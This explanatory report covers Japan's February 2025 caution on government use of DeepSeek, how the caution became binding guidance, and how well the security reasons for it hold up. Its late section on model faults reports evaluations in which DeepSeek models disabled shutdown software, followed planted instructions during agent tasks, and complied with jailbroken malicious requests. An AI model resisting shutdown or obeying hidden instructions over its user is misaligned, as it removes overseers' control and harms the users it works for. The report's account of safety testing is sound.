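# Japan's February 2025 caution on government use of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models

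## What did Japan's government tell its ministries about DeepSeek in February 2025?

On 6 February 2025, Japan's central government sent its ministries and agencies a written caution about using "DeepSeek and other generative AI" for official work. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or program code on request. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose chatbot had become a worldwide success only days before. The government asked officials to weigh the risk of a service that keeps its data abroad under foreign law, and to consult the state's cybersecurity specialists before deciding whether to use it. A ministry that had done both could still choose to use DeepSeek. In May 2025 the government added the caution to its binding rules on generative AI, where it remains.

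### DeepSeek and the shock of January 2025

DeepSeek, founded in 2023, develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text how to write and answer questions. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a direct competitor to the American company OpenAI's GPT-4o. The cost of training it drew much of the attention. The company announced that training had taken two months and cost about $5.6 million, according to *DeepSeekの登場とその後への影響* (Takahashi, 2025), a conference paper on DeepSeek's arrival and its effects. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers.

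The markets took a week to react. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the American chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value on Monday 27 January. (The paper also mistakenly gives the date of the crash as R1's release date.) The Nasdaq share index fell 3.1%, according to a CNBC report cited by ClearanceJobs, an American news site on security-cleared work. Radio Free Asia's *DeepSeek dilemma* recorded that DeepSeek's app had by then overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. A cheap, high-quality Chinese model unsettled the many people who had assumed that the United States held a strong lead over China in AI. On 28 January the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that the National Security Council was looking into the security implications (Axios, *White House "looking into" national security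 implications of DeepSeek's AI*, 2025).

### The app and the downloadable model

"DeepSeek" can mean the company, its chatbot or its models, and much of the argument about the Japanese caution depends on which one the speaker means.

Most people use DeepSeek as a hosted service, through its app, its website, or software that a firm has connected to DeepSeek's programming interface. In each case, the text they enter goes to DeepSeek's servers, where the model runs. DeepSeek then holds a copy of that text, and the country where the servers are located has legal power over it. The privacy policy that DeepSeek (2025) updated on 14 February covers its apps, websites, software and related services, and names a company with its registered address in China as the responsible party. The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, listed much the same channels, including programming interfaces, in its *Warning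 Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025).

DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, which means that DeepSeek publishes their weights, or parameters. These are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. A ministry or company with suitable computers can download a model and run it itself, so what its staff type stays on its own machines instead of going to DeepSeek. It can also train the model further for its own purposes, which produces a derived model.

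So the worry about data reaching China applies to the hosted service. India's IT ministry made this distinction early. International Business Times India's *Finance Ministry urges employees to avoid using ChatGPT, DeepSeek for official work* reported the IT ministry's view that hosting open-source models on Indian servers could manage the privacy concerns. A downloaded model raises other questions, such as how its makers trained it and what it answers on political subjects, which changing the server does not resolve.

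### From a minister's speech to a written notice

Japan's ministries had agreed in May 2023 on rules for staff use of ChatGPT and similar services, and they revised the rules that September. The March 2025 version, *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ（第2.1版）* (2025), explains that when anyone can use a cloud service by accepting its standard terms, a ministry usually cannot negotiate special treatment for its data. Officials may therefore not enter confidential information into such a service. To use it with other material, they must apply for permission, and an authorised officer must examine the purpose and the range of users before approving the request. The rules also covered DeepSeek's public chatbot, so officials who used it at work without permission were already breaking them before the government mentioned DeepSeek.

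At the end of January, Japan had no measure aimed at DeepSeek itself. Japan Today's *Japan to outline steps for AI development, use amid DeepSeek rise* noted that the government was preparing a bill on AI but had not yet announced restrictions like those other governments were adopting. But on 31 January Itsunori Onodera, policy chief of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, objected to the chatbot's answer about the disputed Senkaku Islands and called on people to stop downloading it. Around the same time, Taiwan was barring its public employees from using the service.

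Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, was the first official to advise Japan's ministries on DeepSeek. He spoke on Saturday 1 February in Nago, Okinawa. The Japanese public broadcaster NHK reported the speech the next day, and Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Followed by Japan Issues Deepfake Warning... "Do Not Use Public Officials* relayed it from South Korea. (Radio Free Asia places the speech on the Friday, but NHK's date is better supported.) Taira said the issue was whether DeepSeek properly protected personal information. He said officials should refrain from using it until the concerns had gone away, "or be cautious if they must use it". Retellings, including the South Korean headline, tend to omit the second half of that advice, which left room for officials to use DeepSeek.

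Taira also said that the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), Japan's data protection regulator, should respond if necessary to protect users' personal information. He would alert the ministries through NISC, the cybersecurity centre in the Cabinet Secretariat, the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Both steps followed within the week.

The PPC acted first, publishing a short statement entitled "Information on DeepSeek" on Monday 3 February. (South Korea's regulator, which has an almost identical English name, was conducting its own inquiry into DeepSeek at the time.) The commission said it singled out DeepSeek because the service's privacy policy, unlike those of other services in Japan, existed only in Chinese and English. It therefore set out the important parts in Japanese. Hiroshima University's *Notice Concerning Generated AI such as DeepSeek, etc*, a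 message from the university's computer security team, gives an English version. According to the statement, DeepSeek stores the data it acquires, including personal information, on servers in China, and Chinese laws and regulations apply to that data. MLex's *Japan users warned of DeepSeek's data practices by Japanese privacy regulator* (2025) identifies the laws the commission meant as those on personal data, data security, cybersecurity and intelligence.

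The PPC drew both points from DeepSeek's own published policy. In making them, it did not accuse the company of wrongdoing or tell anyone to stop using the service. This was the only official step that week addressed to users in general.

The February notice came three days later, on Thursday 6 February. NHK covered it that evening in a report that survives in a blog post, *Japanese government agencies warned about generative AI developed by China's Deepseek* (2025). According to this copy, the government acted in light of the PPC's statement. Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshimasa Hayashi, the government's main spokesman, told a press conference that the government had issued the notice so that ministries would follow its policy thoroughly. He added that the ministries and specialist agencies concerned would keep gathering information about AI together. In this account, Hayashi announced no new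 policy or investigation of DeepSeek.

### What the notice contained

The best guide to the notice's wording is the binding guideline on generative AI that the government adopted on 27 May 2025, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2025), or DS-920. One item in it cites the notice by title, date and issuer and restates its instruction.

The secretariat of the executive committee of the Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society sent the notice to government bodies. The Digital Agency, which runs Japan's digital policy and shared government IT, hosts the council. NHK attributed the notice to the committee itself, but the guideline and Hiroshima University both attribute it to the secretariat. The notice was a *jimu renraku* (office communication), which is less formal than the committee's own agreement on ChatGPT or its decision adopting the guideline.

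In the guideline's restatement, officials must first fully recognise the risks that come from using a service. It gives one example. Where a provider has placed its servers outside Japan, local law applies, and the local authorities may censor or seize what is on them. Neither China nor DeepSeek appears in this example. The notice itself seems to have been more pointed, since Hiroki Habuka, in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, describes it as mainly highlighting that DeepSeek's data sits on servers in China under Chinese jurisdiction. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington.)

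The instruction applies even when a ministry buys nothing. Under Japan's IT procurement agreement, ministries check purchases of IT equipment and services for supply-chain risk and take expert advice on them. An official could start using a free chatbot without triggering this check, because there is no purchase. The secretariat asked officials to act in the spirit of the agreement in such cases too.

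They must then seek advice from NISC and "judge appropriately" after receiving it, so the decision stays with the ministry. The executive committee's revision of the guideline (2026) keeps this instruction but replaces NISC with the National Cybersecurity Office.

DeepSeek plainly prompted the notice, but the secretariat framed the risk in terms of where the servers are and whose law governs them. The notice's title refers to "DeepSeek and other generative AI", and the notice never uses the phrase "Chinese AI". Taken literally, its example about foreign servers applies to an American chatbot running in an American data centre as well as to DeepSeek, but not to a Chinese model that a ministry has downloaded onto its own machines in Tokyo. The Digital Agency's template for ministries' internal staff rules, *生成AIシステム利活用ルール（ひな形 Ver1.0）* (2025), refers staff to the notice and repeats the warning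 about foreign law, censorship and seizure for publicly available cloud services of any nationality, even when staff enter nothing confidential.

### When must officials ask for advice?

Accounts differ on when the notice required government bodies to consult NISC and the Digital Agency. According to the copy of NHK's report, they must do so before deciding whether to use DeepSeek at all. Habuka says they must do so only in cases involving systems for national security and public safety, or systems that handle highly confidential information. By Habuka's account, an official who wanted DeepSeek's help with a public speech would need only the ordinary permission.

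The guideline supports NHK's version. Its sentence covers the use of generative AI for government work and does not limit the duty to any class of system. The whole guideline also excludes systems that handle state secrets or sensitive information on security and public order, so a duty to consult NISC only about such systems would apply to almost nothing the guideline covers. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the committee was restating the notice nearly four months later and could have simplified it. Habuka's list of sensitive systems may reflect a passage that the guideline does not repeat, or the terms of the procurement agreement. Even so, officials probably had to take advice before any use at work.

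The accounts also differ on whom ministries should ask. All three mention NISC. NHK's report and Habuka's paper also mention the Digital Agency, but the guideline's sentence does not.

Habuka also argues that, apart from the point about Chinese servers, the notice largely repeated guidance from 2023. That is true of the ban on entering confidential information, but less true of the duty to seek advice. The March 2025 version of the ChatGPT agreement does not require ministries to consult NISC. It directs them to a different committee, on AI strategy, and only when they plan to handle confidential material under an individual contract. The consultation with cybersecurity specialists therefore appears to be new for generative AI.

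### What it left open

The restated instruction includes no test for an appropriate judgement and leaves unclear what "other generative AI" covers. If the phrase covers every service with servers abroad, ministries would have to consult NISC about most well-known chatbots, which seems more than the secretariat would have wanted from a notice prompted by one company. It is also unclear whether downloaded models are covered. The title is broad enough to include them, but the guideline describes a risk from using a *service*, and a model on a ministry's own computers sends nothing to a foreign server.

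The notice gave instructions to government bodies and placed no duty on citizens or companies. Habuka found no specific Japanese restriction on private use of DeepSeek, and the firms that blocked it, including Toyota and SoftBank, chose to do so themselves. Hiroshima University's security team passed the PPC's two points on to the university's members with links to both documents, but did not add a ban.

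The notice told Japanese officials to ask before using DeepSeek, but some foreign reporting described it as a ban. On the day the notice came out, *China never requires companies to secretly collect data*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, listed Japan among the countries that had prohibited state bodies from using DeepSeek's chatbot.

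## How does the caution work as a rule, and how does it differ from a ban?

A ban would refuse every request to use DeepSeek, but the Japanese rule requires the official's ministry to decide each request after an application, a risk check and outside advice. Most of this procedure comes from two agreements that predate DeepSeek's fame, the 2023 agreement on ChatGPT and the IT procurement agreement, which the February notice combined.

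### The 2023 agreement on chatbots

When Japan's ministries received the notice, they were working under the second version of the ChatGPT agreement, dated 15 September 2023. The agreement classifies generative AI by the type of contract it is used under, regardless of who made it.

The rules are strictest for chatbots offered on standard terms, which officials may use only with permission and without confidential information. Under the part of the government's cybersecurity standards that the executive committee attached, the official reads the provider's terms, confirms that the risk is acceptable and applies for permission. An authorised officer reviews that assessment and, on approving it, records the service and appoints someone to manage its use. The committee said it was worried about "shadow IT", meaning cloud services that staff use without approval. A ministry cannot track who uses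 such services, or how, and the risk of leaks rises.

A ministry that signed its own contract with a provider had more freedom and could put some moderately sensitive material into the system if it met certain conditions. These included assessing the risks, logging what users typed and at first limiting who could use the system. The ministry also needed the consent of an inter-ministry committee on AI.

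No rule in the agreement depended on the provider's nationality. In January 2025, an official applying to use DeepSeek would have followed the same steps as one applying to use ChatGPT, and the ministry alone would have judged both requests.

### The IT procurement agreement

The practice of consulting outside experts comes from the ministries' December 2018 IT procurement agreement. The agreement deals with supply-chain risk, the danger that a supplier, or a government with power over that supplier, could use a product to spy on the buyer or disrupt its work. Press reports at the time treated the agreement as a move against the Chinese telecommunications equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, though it names neither company nor China. It let the government reject suppliers on expert advice, one purchase at a time, without publishing a blacklist.

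Only a purchase sets this arrangement in motion, which is why the notice had to extend its reasoning to free apps.

### How the notice became binding

The instruction is now item 4 of section 6.1.1 of the generative AI guideline, DS-920. The executive committee classes the guideline as "normative", which means ministries must obey it when they build and run information systems. The first edition incorporated the content of the ChatGPT agreement, which the committee has since abolished. The first edition applied in full to systems that ministries buy or use from April 2026, the start of fiscal 2026, and until then ministries were to follow it as far as they could. The committee revised the guideline on 12 June 2026, and the revision took general effect on 1 September.

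Item 4 was already in the 2025 edition, and the 2026 edition made only two changes to it. It replaced NISC with the National Cybersecurity Office as the adviser, and it dropped "for example" from the start of the warning that local authorities may censor or seize data on servers abroad. On a strict reading, this is now the only risk the item describes, which would weaken any argument that item 4 also covers the risks of a downloaded model. But the committee's marked-up comparison of the two editions does not show the words as a deletion, so the change may be only a tidying of the text.

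The guideline does not cover systems that handle state secrets, sensitive information on security and public order, critical information protected under a 2024 economic security law, or documents classed as secret under the government's records rules. Other rules determine whether a defence official may use DeepSeek in those cases. The committee "expects" independent administrative agencies, which are public bodies separate from the ministries, to follow the guideline. It does not bind local governments, which may consult it as they see fit.

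The 2026 edition leaves another gap, probably by accident. The committee extended the guideline from text to speech and generated images. It set no specific measures for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, or for systems that take in pictures or video. Only the general oversight arrangements apply to these, and they do not include section 6.1.1. Item 4 therefore appears not to cover an official who uses DeepSeek as an agent to write and run code, although the notice, with its broad title, would still apply.

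Oversight is stronger for systems that ministries build or buy than for free apps. Each ministry has a chief AI officer, who reports on its use of generative AI to an advisory board about once a quarter. The Digital Agency also checks plans for new systems. They learn of a free app only if an official asks for permission to use it or someone notices it in use. Item 4 carries no penalty and does not require a ministry to publish the advice it received or the decision it made.

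The guideline's other tools do not cover where a model comes from. To decide whether a project is high-risk, officials consider whether an error could do serious harm, who will use the system, and whether an official will check the output. (The 2025 version also included a question about whether the system would store or learn from confidential or personal data, but the committee dropped it.) None of the 33 requirements in the procurement checklist concerns the country of origin. A ministry could complete both forms correctly without learning that a model was Chinese.

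### One task, three tools

If an official wants a summary of a published government white paper, the rules give different results depending on the tool.

If the official wants to use DeepSeek's own app, the ban on confidential information does not apply, because the white paper is public. The official still needs permission, because the app is available to anyone on standard terms. The ministry should also check those terms for conflicts with its procurement and contract checklists. Item 4 applies too. Because the app's servers are in China, the warning about local law is relevant, and the ministry must ask the National Cybersecurity Office for advice before it decides. It may then approve the use. The duty to seek advice is the same for a published white paper as for an unpublished but unclassified draft. This looks heavy-handed, but it makes some sense because an official's questions can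 show what a ministry is working on even when the document is public.

A ministry that wants to use an American chatbot with servers in the United States needs the same permission and, on a literal reading of item 4, the same advice. The committee didn't list trusted countries or set a test for how far a foreign government's powers extend, so the text gives the ministry no grounds for treating the two chatbots differently. Any difference has to come from the Cybersecurity Office's advice or the ministry's own judgement. The procurement agreement works in much the same way, since its wording is neutral and experts apply it case by case.

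The warning also depends on where the servers are, not on the nationality of the company that runs them. If an American company kept a ministry's data in Tokyo, the warning would not apply, even if American law still gave the authorities some power over the company.

A company could download DeepSeek's weights and train them further, and a cloud provider could run the resulting model on a registered platform in a Japanese data centre under a contract with the ministry. The official's text would then go neither to DeepSeek nor to China, so the argument about servers in China would not apply.

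The ministry could even use a derived model for confidential material that officials may not normally enter into DeepSeek's app. When it buys a cloud service for confidential information, it must normally choose from ISMAP, the government's register of cloud services that have passed a security assessment. According to footnote 23, which the committee added in 2026 from text on the ISMAP website, the government will normally treat data handled by an AI model as meeting ISMAP's requirements if the cloud company has registered its AI platform and the platform's security controls cover that data. The individual models need no registration, and ISMAP assesses how a provider protects data rather than who trained the model.

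However, the committee states that a ministry using a registered service must still follow the rest of the guideline. It tells ministries to consider the risk of politically slanted output, and of output that harms the national interest because a model does not adequately reflect language, culture or history. Both are plausible concerns about a model whose training began in China. Because a contract is a purchase, the procurement agreement also applies, and the experts could, in principle, object to the model's origin at that stage.

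They would first have to know about it. The checklist requires a supplier to be able to identify the model and its version, and the ministry should try, within reason, to find out about training data and methods. But a supplier could truthfully name its own derived model without mentioning DeepSeek.

It is unclear whether item 4 covers a model that sends nothing abroad. If it did, ministries would have to consult the Cybersecurity Office about every generative AI tool, including those the Digital Agency provides. Reading item 4 as limited to foreign servers is more workable, and under that reading it would not cover the derived model.

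### How other governments' measures compare

Taiwan and Australia decided in advance whether government bodies could use DeepSeek. Taiwan's restrictions, which The Asia Business Daily mentioned along with Italy's, were in place before Japan's digital minister gave his advice. On 4 February, Australia's Department of Home Affairs directed government bodies to keep DeepSeek's products, apps and web services off their systems and devices, and to remove any they found. Both governments named the company, while the restated Japanese instruction names it only when citing the notice's title.

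South Korea began with a notice much like Japan's. On 4 February its interior ministry wrote to central agencies and 17 metropolitan and provincial governments asking for caution with generative AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Issues Official Notice Advising Caution in Using DeepSeek*. The notice covered ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek and advised officials not to enter personal information. *Ministries restrict DeepSeek's AI service usage over privacy and data protection concerns* (Seong, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 6 February several ministries had gone further and restricted DeepSeek. A Japanese ministry could do the same under item 4, by taking advice and then refusing every request. The South Korean blocks are therefore better compared with the decisions of individual Japanese ministries than with the Japanese notice.

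The American measure is the most far-reaching of these and rests on a law that also dates from December 2018. According to the Federal Register, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act set up a council of officials from several departments, which can recommend orders to bar a supplier from government purchasing or to remove its products from government systems. The Department of Homeland Security used the law against DeepSeek in an order dated 24 July 2026, which became public in October. Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, pointed out that the news came a couple of days after DeepSeek released a new model. The release cannot have prompted the order, which dates from July.

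Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes an order that requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". They may request exceptions. The order excludes national security systems, much as the Japanese guideline does.

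The American order and the Japanese rule treat the white paper differently. An American civilian agency needs an exception to use DeepSeek's app, whereas a Japanese ministry may approve its use. The order does not cover an American chatbot, but the literal wording of item 4 does. The largest difference concerns the derived model, because the order depends on who made the technology and the Japanese rule depends mainly on where the data goes. Read naturally, the order's phrase about third-party products covers a model that another company has built from DeepSeek's weights, wherever the servers are. The same model largely satisfies the Japanese rule if it runs in Tokyo.

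Each approach has drawbacks. An American agency has to find out which of its suppliers' products contain DeepSeek's technology, which may not be clear from their names. Once it knows, it has a clear instruction. The Japanese rule can accommodate harmless uses, such as studying how DeepSeek's chatbot behaves, and it spares the government from publicly accusing a Chinese company. But two ministries can decide similar requests differently, and an official cannot know the answer before applying.

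The Japanese technology news site ITmedia NEWS covered the American order on 20 October, explaining its two parts and legal basis but not relating them to Japan's rules. The guideline in force does not take account of the order, because the executive committee adopted the revision six weeks before the order's date. The committee has promised to revise the guideline as new risks emerge, so it could add a test based on the supplier without waiting for a new law.

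## How well do the security reasons hold up?

The February notice and item 4 of the guideline give one reason for caution, a foreign state's power over data on servers in its territory. Politicians and foreign governments have added two others, that DeepSeek's answers follow the Chinese government's line and that its models are easier to trick than American ones. The first reason is strong for the hosted service but nearly disappears when a ministry runs the model itself. The other two apply wherever the model runs, but the evidence for them is more mixed.

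### Who can get at the data

In its privacy policy of 14 February 2025, eight days after the notice, DeepSeek stated that it stored users' input on servers in China. It reserved the right to share this data with law enforcement and other public authorities if it believed in good faith that it had to. In its current policy, dated 10 February 2026, DeepSeek is more direct and tells users everywhere that it collects, processes and stores their personal data in China. It keeps what they type for as long as they have an account, though they can delete their chat history. It also uses personal data to train its models.

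Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question* says that the December 2024 version of DeepSeek's policy did not mention where the data was stored. This is probably a mistake, because Japan's PPC had already cited the policy on that point on 3 February 2025.

Several Chinese laws let the state demand such data. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how much this general duty can compel. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 is more specific. It requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies must first follow an approval procedure, but the article does not require them to go to a court. The Cybersecurity Law also requires companies that run networks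 to give these agencies technical help.

The Chinese government responded to foreign concerns on 6 February 2025, the day of the Japanese notice. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Tackles Evolving Info Security Concerns*. This does not address Japan's concern, which was about demands that Chinese law allows.

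South Korea's data protection regulator, the PIPC, examined how DeepSeek handled user data and announced its findings on 24 April 2025 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). It found that DeepSeek had sent South Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their consent. DeepSeek had also sent the full text of their prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek replied that Volcano Engine was a separate legal entity and that the transfers were needed to improve security and the user interface. The regulator saw no need to send whole prompts for those purposes, and DeepSeek stopped doing so on 10 April.

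The problems the South Korean regulator, the PIPC, found were mostly failures of disclosure and consent, which DeepSeek could correct. Nam Seok, the PIPC's head of investigations, noted that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, but that DeepSeek had not told its users it did so. DeepSeek added an option for users to keep their text from being used for training, and Nam expected its practices to meet South Korean standards if it carried out the remaining recommendations. In the newspaper's account, the regulator did not report that the Chinese state had obtained any data. But better disclosure leaves the data in China, so these changes do little to address Japan's concern.

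An official could fairly object that the American government can also compel American providers to hand over data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid order obtain data that an American provider controls, even on servers abroad. When Japan issued its notice, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also let American intelligence agencies compel providers to help them collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. Those foreigners could include Japanese officials, and the agencies did not need a warrant for each person.

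Japan still has good reasons to worry less about American access. A provider can challenge a demand in court, a special court reviews the Section 702 programme, and the United States is Japan's ally. But these reasons concern what kind of state is making the demand, which item 4 does not mention. The objection therefore shows that the rule's wording is incomplete, but not that DeepSeek's app is safe.

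If a ministry downloads the weights and runs the model itself, the argument about data access mostly no longer applies. As Christakis points out, the ministry also stops depending on DeepSeek's security, which was poor at first. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found an unprotected DeepSeek database containing more than a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys.

Downloading the model carries a smaller risk. The security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It did find versions altered by other people that could run arbitrary code on the user's computer as the model loaded. Another company, HiddenLayer, noted that the official configuration required a setting that allows code supplied with the model to run. A ministry can deal with most of these risks by using the official files,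 reading the code and keeping the computer off the internet.

### Slanted answers

The complaint about slant also came up in the Diet, Japan's parliament, at about the same time. In a CSIS paper, Hiroki Habuka describes an argument there over DeepSeek's description of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, as China's "inherent territory". Habuka does not name the questioner or give the date, but it was almost certainly Itsunori Onodera, in the lower house's Budget Committee on 31 January 2025, the day he called on people to stop downloading the app. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba answered that the government would speed up work on an AI law, under which it would first issue guidance and then take stronger measures if that did not work. His reply, as Habuka gives it, concerned AI risks in general and included no restriction on DeepSeek.

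One strange answer from a chatbot is weak evidence, because the same model can answer differently the next time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured the slant more systematically, but it has an interest in the result. CAISI is part of NIST, the standards institute within the Commerce Department. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates", as quoted in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

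In that evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines, so a filter on DeepSeek's website cannot explain the result. In a second evaluation that December, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its answers to questions in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, much like those of DeepSeek's R1-0528, an update of R1. Its answers to questions in English agreed with only 7%. CAISI also tested it in Spanish and Arabic, but not in Japanese.

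A Japanese study, *Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era*, filled that gap in October 2026. The Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), a think tank in Tokyo, published it in English. An officer of the civic technology group Code for Japan wrote the study and tested nine models for it on 13–15 August. Six were American: Claude, GPT, Grok, Perplexity's Sonar and two generations of Gemini. The others were DeepSeek, Kimi and Namazu, which the Japanese company Sakana AI built from Kimi K2.6.

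The journalist Daisuke Furuta asked each model 15 questions about disputes between Japan and China, ten times each in Japanese, English and Chinese, and described the results in a newsletter, *AIの回答は、中国と日本の主張のどちらを根拠にしているのか* (2026). The models had to answer yes or no, explain the answer and list their sources. Across 3,976 answers, the share matching the Chinese government's position was 16.8% in Japanese, 21.6% in English and 33.8% in Chinese.

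For each question, the study counted the answers that agreed with a Chinese official or state media statement. This measure has an important limit, which the study acknowledges, because an answer can agree with Beijing and be correct, or agree for reasons unrelated to Beijing. South Korea, for example, also objects when Japanese leaders visit the Yasukuni Shrine, which honours convicted war criminals among Japan's war dead.

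The two Chinese models do stand out, as both matched China's position in more than 60% of their answers in Chinese. When asked whether serious human rights abuses take place in Xinjiang, most models said yes in every language, but Kimi said no nine times out of ten in Chinese and refused to answer in Japanese and English. DeepSeek also said no nine times out of ten in Chinese when the author tried the question in July, but only once in August. The model was not searching the web, so the author thinks DeepSeek had changed it. Users of the hosted service may therefore get a different answer next month without warning. Downloaded weights stay the same until the user changes them, so a ministry can test the same model it will use.

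The English results look quite different, and they varied more with the question than a purely Chinese problem would suggest.

| Question, asked in English | Answers citing a Japanese government site | Answers matching China's position |
|---|---|---|
| The Senkaku Islands, treated water from Fukushima, and strikes on enemy bases (three questions) | over 60% | 0–1% |
| Visits to the Yasukuni Shrine | 24.4% | 86.7% |
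| Whether Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's November 2025 remarks on Taiwan were interference in China's affairs | 3.3% | 55.6% |
| Whether the Takaichi government's view of history shows a revival of militarism | 2.2% | 62.2% |

Each question produced about 90 answers in English, ten from each model, of which 60 came from American models. On the militarism question, 62.2% of the answers, or 56, were yes. Even if DeepSeek, Kimi and Namazu had said yes every time, at least 26 of the 56 must have come from American models. For the Yasukuni question, the same calculation gives at least 48 of the 60 answers from American models. On the Senkaku Islands, at most one answer in 90 took China's side, so in English DeepSeek gave the answer that had angered Onodera no more than once in ten tries.

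So the slant is only partly specific to Chinese models. Some of it comes from what a model can find to read. In English, the models cited Chinese state and party media 690 times and 19 major Japanese news organisations only 99 times, out of 8,471 sources. Eight of the 52 Japanese government sites that the author tested, including the foreign ministry's, blocked AI systems from fetching pages while they were composing an answer. The Chinese foreign ministry's site was open, as Yam News (2026), in *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中*, also noted. (The author tested this access through Anthropic's system alone, so other companies' systems might get different results.)

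Opening the sites would probably help, but the Yasukuni result suggests it would not be enough. About a quarter of the answers on the shrine cited the Japanese government's page about it, yet this question produced the most answers on China's side. Outside endorsement may matter more. *日本は「土俵にいない」* (Furuta, 2026) reports that the study's author suggested the models were firm about the Fukushima water because the International Atomic Energy Agency had backed Japan's position.

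China makes the same accusation against Japan. China Military's *Japan's dangerous attempt to use AI to whitewash crimes of aggression* (2026) accuses Gennai, the Digital Agency's generative AI platform for government staff, of "selective algorithmic framing" of history. The article comes from a Chinese military news site and is not a neutral assessment. Still, both governments assume that officials will absorb views from the output of the AI tools they use. That seems a real danger for an official drafting a briefing on the Senkakus, but a small one for someone summarising a fisheries report.

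### Faults in the model itself

The third reason concerns how easily someone can make a model misbehave. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help it would normally refuse, such as writing malicious software. Agent hijacking affects models that act for a user, for example by reading and sending email. An attacker hides instructions in a message or web page, and the model follows them instead of the user's.

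AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports the most recent tests, by a Chinese AI safety group. The group found DeepSeek's latest model safer than earlier ones, but still able to disable software meant to shut it down and liable to follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

CAISI's newest evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 1 May 2026, compared the abilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on nine sets of tasks. V4 Pro came close to the best scores in mathematics but was far behind in cybersecurity, where it solved 32% of the tasks against 71% for GPT-5.5. Overall, CAISI placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, which is a reason to choose another model for difficult work but not a security fault. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest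 to it in ability and price, on five of seven sets of tasks. CAISI reported no results for hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship, so this evaluation cannot show whether V4 Pro is safer than its predecessors.

The main evidence for those faults is still CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, which compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as those running on the leading American models. In one simulated test that Christakis describes, attackers got V3.1 to send phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords, in 48% of attempts, but never succeeded with GPT-5.

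CAISI's political interest is a reason to read its press release carefully, but probably not to dismiss gaps this large. Private security firms found similar weaknesses in R1. WithSecure ranked it 17th of 19 models for resistance to planted instructions, with attacks succeeding 77% of the time on R1 and 27% on OpenAI's o1-preview. CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but seven months later it found V4 Pro generally cheaper. The age of the security results is a bigger weakness, since DeepSeek has replaced all the models tested. The results remain relevant to any model that a company built from R1 or V3.1.

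Japan does not appear to have published a test of its own. A report on the concrete effects of AI safety problems, which Japan's AI Safety Institute (2025) commissioned from NRI Secure Technologies, draws on literature and interviews.

How much these faults matter depends on what the model is used for. Officials who summarise documents have little reason to jailbreak the tool, so jailbreaking is mainly a problem for chatbots open to the public. Hijacking is more serious because it lets an attacker use an official's access against the ministry, and running the model in Tokyo does not prevent it. However, item 4 appears not to cover AI agents, so the duty to seek advice is clearest for chatbots, where the model's faults can do the least damage.

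### Can further training fix the models?

Habuka argues that Japanese companies can "substantially" reduce national security bias and missing safeguards by training DeepSeek's models further. If so, most of the second and third objections would not apply to a good derived model, nor would the first if the model ran in Japan. Habuka, writing in early 2025, cited no measurements. The JIIA study provides a partial check, though it used a model from a different Chinese developer.

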